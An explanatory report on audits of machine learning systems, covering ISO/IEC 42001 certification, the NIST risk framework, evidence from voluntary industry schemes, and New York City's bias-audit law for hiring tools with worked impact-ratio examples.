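# Industry standards and regulator-mandated audits for machine learning systems: how each works, what shapes it, and what it does for accountability

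## What an audit is, and the difference between a standard and a mandate

An audit examines an organisation, its records or its products against stated requirements and ends in a reported conclusion. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which outside accountants examine a company's books and tell investors and lenders whether its financial statements are reliable. Companies and legislatures have since applied audits to machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data. Some companies choose to meet an industry standard and pay an outside body to confirm that they do. Others obtain an audit because a law requires one. New York City passed such a law for hiring software in 2021. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois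 Enacts AI Safety Law*.

To keep the terms distinct, this section uses a hypothetical vendor that sells a model for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads the applications for a job, the model scores each one, and recruiters read them from the highest score down.

### The basic terms

Suppose an analyst runs ten thousand old applications through the model and calculates what share of the men and what share of the women land in the top tenth. This is an evaluation, which is a test or measurement of what a model does. She can't yet say whether the vendor passes or fails, because nobody has set the result it should reach.

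*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an audit as gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils requirements specified beforehand. National standards bodies agree on common texts through these two organizations. The object can be a product, such as the ranking model, or a management system, which is the way the vendor runs its work, including who approves a new version, who checks the training data, and what happens when a rejected applicant complains. Once there are requirements to judge against, the analyst's count could serve as evidence, along with the vendor's records and interviews with its staff.

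Audit criteria are the requirements an auditor judges against. Drawing on their experience of auditing hiring tools, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that criteria must be conditions an auditor can verify or observe, and must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. By that test, "The vendor compared selection rates by sex within the past twelve months and kept the results" is an acceptable criterion, but "The model treats applicants fairly" is not. Lam and colleagues also distinguish audits from risk or impact assessments, which produce an open-ended list of things that might go wrong. An audit has to reach a conclusion so that its readers can act on it.

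Measuring a model and judging the evidence about it are different jobs, and specialists disagree about whether the same organisation should do both. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the leading AI companies to do both, checking the companies' safety claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, finds it odd that so much of the literature combines the two. He doubts that one organisation needs both the skills togather evidence, for example by trying to break into a company's network, and the skills to judge evidence that others produced, as in a review of the company's own risk report.

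Certification is an outside body's written statement that a vendor meets a published standard. Accreditation applies to the certification body itself. An accreditation body examines it and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in its work, so a vendor can be certified to a standard but not accredited to it. Companies often blur this distinction. Workday (2025), which sells software for managing staff, announced that it had achieved "accreditation" to an ISO standard when it had obtained a certificate.

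Conformity assessment is any demonstration that a thing fulfils specified requirements. It includes laboratory testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. A vendor that checks its own product and declares that it conforms has also carried out a conformity assessment. In product law, the term often refers more narrowly to the procedure by which a seller shows that a product meets legal requirements. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity, whoever signs it, conveys assurance but does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.

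Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found people using "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that the words were losing their meaning. Even careful writers define the terms differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "audit" for a largely retrospective check on a system's outcomes, and prefer "assurance" for work that also examines how the system is built and aims at improvement. Both count as audits under the ISO/IEC definition.

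### Internal and third-party review

The same examination carries different weight depending on who performs it. When the vendor's own compliance staff examine the ranking model, they perform a first-party, or internal, audit. An audit by a consultant acting on the vendor's behalf and under its control is also first-party, even if the vendor calls the review "external". An employer that inspects the model before buying it performs a second-party audit, because it has an interest as a user. A third-party auditor is independent of the vendor and has no interest as a user.

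Regulators do not fit neatly into this scheme. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, because they represent users, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. In debates about AI, "third-party" nearly always means a private firm or nonprofit outside both the developer and its customers.

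Internal audits are useful because the vendor's staff know the system, can look at anything, and can fix a fault before the product ships. But the staff also have a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues point out that outside auditors, by contrast, may lack the data and records they need.

### Why a model is harder to audit than a set of accounts

A ranking model is harder to audit than a company's accounts, which describe past transactions and follow settled rules of presentation. In machine learning the computer works out, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much, so no programmer can show the auditor the line of code that makes the model favour one kind of career history over another. The auditor has to infer the model's behaviour from tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group,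 says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want are "notoriously difficult" to construct. Vendors also retrain the model or change the software around it, and employers start using it in new ways, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Results also depend on where the system is used. A model that ranks men and women evenly among applicants for nursing posts may not do so among applicants for warehouse jobs, and the auditor can rarely foresee every place where a customer will use it.

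### Two questions behind "voluntary or mandatory"

Who requires an audit and who writes its criteria are separate questions, though the usual division into voluntary and mandatory audits combines them. ISO lists several possible sources of criteria, including management-system standards, an organisation's own policies, and statutes and regulations. A company can therefore choose to be audited against a government's criteria, and a legislature can require audits that use criteria written by someone else.

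| | Private bodies, the profession or the company itself supply the criteria | A public authority writes the criteria or runs the framework |
|---|---|---|
| **No law requires the audit** | Workday's certificate under an ISO standard | California's framework for independent verification organisations |
| **A law requires the audit** | Illinois's yearly audit of large AI developers | New York City's bias audit of hiring tools |

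Workday resembles the invented vendor because its customers use its software to manage people. In June 2025 it announced that the assessor Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. No law required the certificate, and no legislature or regulator wrote the standard. A vendor might still feel it had little choice about certification if large employers refused to buy from uncertified vendors.

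California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms this: no developer has to undergo an audit or hire one of the "independent verification organisations" that a state agency will designate. The law fits this cell only loosely, because the state will set criteria for who qualifies as an auditor, but each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. Workday provides a clearer case. In the same announcement, it also reported an independent attestation that its programme aligns with the AI Risk Management Framework, which was written by a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Workday sought the attestation by choice.

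New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, set the formula for the bias calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The legal duty falls on the employers that buy the tool, although the auditor examines the vendor's model.

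The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power, so it would not cover a small seller of ranking software. From 2028, the companies it covers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without setting them out, which leaves the method to the auditing profession. It also lists the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer writes the framework and must then comply with it. The company under audit therefore writes a good part of the criteria it is audited against.

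How much such a duty requires therefore depends on how mature the profession is. Lam and colleagues found no consensus in 2024 on how to perform AI audits. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, still described the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc. Auditors will have to build "generally accepted" practice for auditing AI safety, in Illinois's case before 2028.

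### Five features that make an audit strict or weak

How strict an audit is depends on its criteria, the auditor's access and independence, whether the results are published, and the consequences of failure, so a voluntary audit can be stricter than a mandated one. An audit can also be strong on one of these features and weak on another. Bogen makes this point by treating independence and the breadth of the inquiry as separate scales.

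Criteria can be vague or exact and, separately, easy or hard to meet. A requirement that the vendor "consider" bias is vague. A requirement to calculate selection rates for every sex and ethnic group is exact, but any result will satisfy it unless it also states how large a gap between groups is acceptable. New York City's rule specifies a detailed calculation but sets no pass mark.

What the auditor can find out depends on her access. With only a customer's login, she could submit made-up applications and see the scores. With deeper access, she could study the training data, the vendor's unpublished test results and the records of its decision to release the model. She might test the model herself, or the vendor might run the tests and give her the evidence to check. Lam and colleagues think direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own method on checking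 the vendor's evidence. Checking costs less at scale, and an auditor who has run the tests herself may be a poor judge of their quality.

An auditor's independence depends partly on money. New York City disqualifies anyone from auditing a tool if they helped develop or distribute it, or have a financial interest in the vendor or in an employer that uses it. Illinois and California let the audited company pay the auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Independence also depends on who controls the audit. Bogen asks whether the developer decides which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor may ask, and how much of the answers others can read.

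Little about most AI audits has been made public. Lam and colleagues report that auditors often publish neither their procedures nor their findings, commonly because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Workday's announcement named its certificates and assessors but gave no findings. In New York City, however, employers must post a summary on their websites with the figures for each group. Illinois developers will have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

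The consequences of failing an audit range from a fine to no penalty. A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and skipping the audit counts as a violation. An Illinois auditor who finds a shortfall must describe and explain it and recommend improvements, but cannot penalise the company. Where no law applies, a vendor that fails its audit can fix the fault, look for a more lenient auditor or drop the matter. Unless the vendor has agreed to publish the result, the employers who buy its model may never learn about the audit.

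## Voluntary standards: what certification shows and why companies seek it

Workday's 2025 certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of three sets of AI rules, describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. It has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that already holds one of those certificates will recognise most of the procedure. ISO/IEC (2023) wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both the hypothetical seller of applicant-ranking software and an employer that buys the software could obtain a certificate.

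### From scope to certificate

The vendor first decides what its management system will cover. It can include the whole company or only some products, as long as it documents the boundary and considers its own circumstances and what customers, regulators and other interested parties expect of it. It also decides which of those expectations the system will address. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, obtained a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Textract, which reads text from scanned documents. The certificate is not evidence about how AWS manages any other service. Similarly, the vendor could certify the chatbot that answers applicants' questions and leave out the ranking model, and an employer who saw only a logo on the vendor's website would not know that the ranking model was excluded.

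Next, the vendor's top managers adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. The vendor also sets AI risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC require these criteria but let the vendor decide which risks are acceptable.

To assess its risks, the vendor then identifies what could go wrong, such as the model ranking women below equally qualified men. It estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and society, judges how likely each outcome is, and compares the result with its criteria. The method has to be consistent enough for the vendor to compare this year's assessment with last year's.

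For each risk it wants to reduce, the vendor chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check. It might compare selection rates before every release, restrict who can alter the model, or have a recruiter read a sample of the low-ranked applications. It must check its choices against a reference list in an annex to the standard. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, groups the listed controls under policy, roles, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, transparency and relations with third parties. The vendor may omit a listed control if it records why, and one permitted reason is that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. The vendor lists the controls and the reasons in a statement of applicability. Managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

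The standard also requires an impact assessment, which covers how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. For the ranking model, this includes the effects on rejected applicants, whom a company could easily overlook if it considered only risks to its own objectives.

Before the outside audit, the vendor must audit itself, have its managers review the findings, and correct any shortcomings. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, describes two stages in the outside audit. In Stage 1, the auditors read the documents, examine the scope and the initial design of the controls, and discuss any gaps. In Stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice and meets the standard's requirements. NSAI bases the length of the audit on the number of staff who work on AI, then adjusts it for the organisation and its AI systems. A vendor with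 six engineers therefore starts from a short audit, even if its model ranks millions of applicants.

If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, typically valid for three years, and returns each year for a smaller surveillance audit. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings", meaning that the auditors reported no shortfall in how AWS manages the four services. This result does not show how accurate or safe the services are.

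### Who checks the certification body

A certificate means little if the body that issued it is careless or hopes to sell the client advice. National bodies accredit certifiers to guard against both problems. For many years the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) linked these national bodies so that a certificate issued in one country would be recognised in another. IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026 and now directs readers to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

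Accreditation bodies can assess organizations that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, which already applied. AWS and Workday obtained their certificates before it was published.

The written rules on conflicts of interest are strict. A certification body may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out a client's internal audit, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". During the certification audit, it can point out an opportunity for improvement but can't recommend a specific solution. It may not outsource the work.

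The requirements for auditors are more modest. Each needs university-level education or training, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of experience with AI. Each must also have completed 24 hours of auditor training and taken part in several earlier audits of management systems. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, bias and impact assessment, but no single member has to know all of it. Team leaders should have taken part in at least three 42001 audits, but because few people had done so in 2025, ISO/IEC allow experience with information-security audits to count instead until the end of 2027. Many of the people leading the first AI audits may therefore have gained their experience in information-security audits.

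Under ISO/IEC rules, the certification body must ask the client before the audit whether any relevant information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well the controls work, is too confidential to show. If the certification body decides it can audit adequately without that information, it can certify the company without ever seeing its source code or data. Otherwise, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.

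### What a certificate leaves open

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Consistent with this, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services.

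A good process can still produce a bad model. Suppose the vendor decides to accept any model that selects women at a rate at least 70 per cent of the rate for men. It tests each release, and the current model comes out at 72 per cent. The vendor records the result, a manager accepts the remaining risk, and the model goes on sale. An auditor who checks the records against the vendor's own criteria may find everything in order, even though women who apply are markedly less likely than men to reach a recruiter and a court might find the gap unlawful. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* traces this to the standard's design, which leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or, in the European Union, law. The vendor could also release a bad model without knowingly accepting any risk, because its staff never thought of a risk and so never tested for it.

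To examine the model itself, an auditor would need criteria for the model. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which uses software that infers emotions from faces as its example, contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue takes an assessor through a single system's technical properties step by step, like a detailed questionnaire. Someone still has to measure those properties. At a 2026 summit on AI standards, the OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not how to measure it (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*).

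Certification still has some value, because a certified vendor has named someone responsible for the ranking model, written down how large a gap between men and women it would accept, and kept the test results. If a rejected applicant later sues, or a regulator investigates, those records may show what the company knew and when. An uncertified vendor might have no such records. The benefit depends on someone outside the company eventually reading them, because the standard does not require the vendor to publish its risk assessment.

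### The NIST framework, which has no certificate

Many American companies instead use the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed through workshops and public comment. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, "map" covers working out where a system operates and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers acting on them. Much of this resembles 42001, which cites the framework.

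NIST's framework is guidance for companies to adapt. It has no requirements that a company passes or fails, and NIST certifies nobody. A company can declare for itself that it follows the framework, or hire an assessor to confirm its alignment, as Workday did. The assessor and client must first agree on what alignment means, so a reader comparing two such attestations would need to see the criteria behind each. White reports that American organisations rely on NIST's work to navigate a patchwork of state laws, in the absence of a general federal law.

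The framework also changes with the government in power. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. However, a September executive order told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the new title does not by itself restrict the framework to more powerful systems. NIST's diagram for the draft keeps the four functions. Version 1.0 remains the finished version until NIST adopts a final text, and companies that have built their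 procedures on it will have to decide whether to follow the revision.

### How many companies hold a certificate

ISO's annual survey, the usual source for such numbers, counts certificates from accredited certification bodies. The 2024 edition, as GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces it, covers sixteen standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 676,232 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. *LAAF* noted in August 2026 that evidence on the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 "remains thin", because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Company announcements show that some large firms have adopted the standard, but not what share of AI developers has.

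Even a count from ISO would need careful reading. The survey's total for ISO 9001 was 837,978 in 2023 and rose by about three-quarters the following year. Companies have used the standard for decades, so the jump more likely reflects a change in which bodies reported their certificates than a rush to certify.

### Why companies seek certification

Customers are the most direct reason companies seek certification. An employer choosing between two sellers of ranking software can't easily inspect how either one develops its models, so it can rely on a certificate instead. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of rules in different countries, lists meeting procurement requirements, demonstrating compliance and reassuring stakeholders among the uses of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Earlier research on ISO 14001 supports the idea that certificates substitute for inspection. *The Strategic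 Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) found that American factories were more likely to certify when their buyers were distant or foreign, and so could not easily inspect the factories themselves.

Companies also expect certification to improve their reputation. When KPMG Canada (2026) obtained its own certificate, it explained that boards and regulators were asking how companies govern AI, and that it had gained experience to share with clients facing the same questions. KPMG sells advice on this subject, so the certificate also serves as advertising. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report gains in reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These are early results. The clinical study appeared in 2024, when the standard was at most a year old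 and few organisations could have been certified for long.

Like customers, insurers must judge a vendor they can't watch. A certificate is quicker to read than a client's internal records, and an insurer might reasonably offer better terms to a vendor that holds one. But it is weak evidence for setting a premium, because it doesn't show how likely a particular model is to cause a loss. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to carry insurance, but that insurance covers damage from failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC state that it is not product liability cover.

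Companies also seek certification for legal protection. A few laws offer a safe harbour, which shields a company from some liability if it follows a named standard. Even without one, BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that regulators and courts often use voluntary standards, such as the NIST framework, to judge whether a company behaved reasonably. BBB National Programs has an interest in this argument because it runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, but the argument is plausible, since a vendor accused of negligence would be better off with a certificate than without one. In Europe, certification may protect companies less than they hope. The legal presumption of conformity comes from following harmonised standards, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a company with a 42001 system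 will have done much of the work but will not gain the presumption.

Finally, companies may hope to avoid regulation. If legislators see an industry policing itself, they may decide that a law is unnecessary, or pass a milder one. Unlike the other benefits of certification, this one also helps competitors that stayed out of the scheme.

### A simple model of the decision

A short inequality shows how much that difference matters. Let *v* be what it costs a firm to join a voluntary scheme and *m* what a legal mandate would cost it. Let *p* be the chance of a mandate without the scheme and *q* the chance with it. Everything the firm gains privately from membership, such as extra sales or cheaper insurance, goes into *b*. The firm joins if

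*v* < (*p* − *q*)*m* + *b*

Suppose that joining a voluntary scheme costs a firm 2 and complying with a mandate would cost it 10. The scheme lowers the chance of a mandate from 0.5 to 0.2 and brings a commercial gain of 0.5. The expected benefit of joining is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is more than the cost of 2, so the firm joins. It would join even without the commercial gain, because the lower chance of a mandate accounts for 3 of the 3.5.

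This calculation assumes that one firm's decision determines whether the scheme succeeds. If there are instead five equal firms, each responsible for a fifth of the effect on legislators, a firm that joins lowers the chance of a mandate by only 0.06, which is worth 0.6 to it. Adding the commercial gain of 0.5 gives 1.1, less than the cost of 2. Whatever the other four do, each firm would rather stay out and benefit from any protection they provide.

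| Firms that join | Net gain to each firm inside | Net gain to each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1.5 | none outside |
| Four | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| One | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| None | none inside | 0 |

All five firms are better off if everyone joins the scheme than if nobody does. But a firm that leaves while the others stay raises its payoff from 1.5 to 2.4, so full membership doesn't last. The problem can arise with fewer than five firms. With two, the gain from joining is exactly 2, and each firm is indifferent.

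The scheme can survive if the private benefit, *b*, is large enough. In the five-firm case, *b* would have to exceed 1.4, which might happen if big customers refused to buy from firms outside the scheme. This gives some reason to expect that procurement does more than fear of legislation to get many small firms to join a voluntary scheme. A trade association could also require its members to join, so that firms would need to be in the scheme to receive the association's other services.

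The inequality omits a benefit that is probably important for AI. A firm that has already catalogued and tested its systems will find a later law cheaper to obey. Suppose joining would cut the cost of a mandate from 10 to 7. After the first of the five firms joined, the chance of a mandate would be 0.44, so that firm's expected saving is 1.32 and its total gain rises from 1.1 to 2.42, which is enough for it to join. By the same arithmetic, a second and third firm also join, but a fourth would gain only 1.88 and stays out. If a mandate is already certain, joining can't prevent it but still brings the commercial benefit of 0.5 and the full saving of 3. A company preparing for European law may therefore have good reason to seek a 42001 certificate even though the law has already passed.

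The model also assumes that firms that join make real changes. If nobody checks, a member could spend 0.5 on paperwork instead of 2 on those changes and still receive the same 1.1. It would gain 0.6, while a diligent member would lose 0.9. Firms can therefore continue to free-ride even when every firm has joined the scheme.

### What happened in other industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies faced public hostility and the prospect of tighter law. In 1988 the American industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Members committed to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. The programme did not require an outside audit for more than a decade.

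King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry association became cleaner. They followed chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Because large plants emit more than small ones, King and Lenox measured each plant's emissions against the level expected for its size and line of business, then compared members with chemical companies outside the association. The companies that took part tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and they had well-known names to protect. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

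Such a comparison can mislead because firms that join may differ from firms that don't in ways the register does not record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, adjusted statistically for companies' choice to join. Across roughly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that plants owned by members released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. This is worse than the model predicts, since shirking alone would leave members no dirtier than outsiders. Members may have polluted more because membership reassured neighbours and regulators, who then applied less pressure.

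*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two-thirds over the same years. The programme had the same codes and the same lack of outside audits, so weak enforcement can't fully explain the pollution result. The model may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so preventing one brings a large private benefit, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mainly on people who live nearby.

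ISO 14001 is more similar to the AI standard because it is also a management-system standard. A company sets its own environmental objectives, and an outside body certifies the system without requiring a particular level of emissions. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities subject to air-pollution law and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with that law. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions faster than uncertified ones. Both studies adjusted for the fact that facilities chose whether to join. Potoski and Prakash use "weak sword" for a scheme that requires outside audits but does not make the results public, and they argue that audits alone can discourage members from shirking.

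Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that certified facilities differed in how seriously they put ISO 14001 into practice, which makes the average look less reassuring. The thorough facilities in the study had better environmental performance afterwards than the superficial ones. Both kinds hold the same certificate, so a customer can't use it to tell them apart.

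The most recent favourable figure is for whole countries. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), published by Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada covering more than two decades. A 1 per cent rise in the number of ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14 per cent fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. Certification may not have caused the fall, because countries where many companies certify may also have stricter laws or be moving away from heavy industry. Both organisations also promote standards. The studies of individual facilities are better evidence of what certification does, because they compare plants under the same national law.

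Outside checking is the most obvious difference between the early Responsible Care programme and ISO 14001, and it fits the pattern in the pollution studies. The schemes differed in other ways too, including who joined and when, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of audits. The accident study suggests that members also make real changes when they would bear much of the harm themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 provides outside checking, since an outside body audits each certified company and can withdraw its certificate. Whether the company would bear much of the harm depends on the risk. A vendor whose software leaks customers' data will probably lose those customers, but one whose hiring model ranks women too low may lose nothing, because the harm falls on applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

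Researchers could test the chemical and environmental schemes because American law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined a scheme. There is no comparable general register of AI errors, biased outcomes or accidents that covers both certified and uncertified companies. Without one, researchers cannot repeat King and Lenox's comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, and even supporters of the voluntary standard would need a legal duty to disclose to show that it works.

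## A legal audit with a fixed test: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely on software to screen job applicants to publish figures on how the software treats each sex and ethnic group. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Auditing Work* as the first law to set up third-party audits of machine learning systems. The figures leave out employers that hire without such software, so researchers can't use them to test whether the law has reduced discrimination. But researchers can read the audits and check the arithmetic, which no outsider can do with the audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

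### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers screening at any stage, so it could apply to the hypothetical vendor's ranking model even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It does not cover software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

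Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on the words "substantially assist", which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined in its 2023 rule. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, the law covers a ranking model if an employer deciding whom to interview gives the model's score 40 per cent of the weight, and work history and a written test 30 per cent each. A rival firm that buys the same model but weights the three equally needs no audit, as long as it never uses the score to overrule the other two.

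Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule and found that civil-society groups had asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test from the definition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The rule also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. A formula whose weights a person set by hand is therefore exempt, even if that person meant to discriminate.

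### What an employer must do

The employer is responsible for the yearly audit, but a vendor may commission one for its customers to use. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The auditor normally works from historical data, the records of how the tool treated real applicants. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the department has set no standard for test data and no threshold for significance. Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's sex or ethnicity. They may omit the main calculation for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided the summary gives the reason and the group's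 basic figures.

The published summary must also give the number of applicants in each group and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. Employers must keep it in the employment section of their website for six months after they last use the tool. They do not have to send it to the city, and the department does not collect the audits in one place.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative process, although the employer need not offer one. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected to the wait in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and feared delays in filling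 nursing jobs. Under the final rule, a standing notice on an employer's careers page is enough, though an applicant who never visits that page may not learn about the tool. Once the notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can screen applicants for any later vacancy without waiting.

A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not make clear whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

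### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which has two versions. For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women. The selection rates are 50 per cent and 40 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8.

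This result is exactly at the threshold of the "four-fifths rule", which American employers know well. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.793. The threshold is a rule of thumb and does not by itself decide whether an employer has discriminated.

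Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 to publish the result and keep using the tool. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The vendor in the previous section, which privately accepted a ratio of 0.72, would have to let its customers publish that figure, but Local Law 144 wouldn't require anyone to improve it.

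The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The department gives an example that shows why the combinations matter. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and women have a ratio of 0.82 against men, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 against the highest-scoring groups. Such figures can be fragile, since the example includes only 12 Asian women. Three of them scored above the median, and if one more had, their ratio would have been 0.44.

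The law sets no pass mark, so its "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense. The auditor has to report the numbers but does not have to give an opinion on them.

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor instead finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. The hypothetical ranking model would be audited this way, and using the median can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

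| | Group A | Group B | Ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Interviewed (top 20 scores) | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 1.0, although applicants from group A were three times as likely to get an interview. The published ratio can also show a disparity when interview rates are equal. If 60 people from group A and 40 from group B scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.67, even if the top 20 contained ten from each group.

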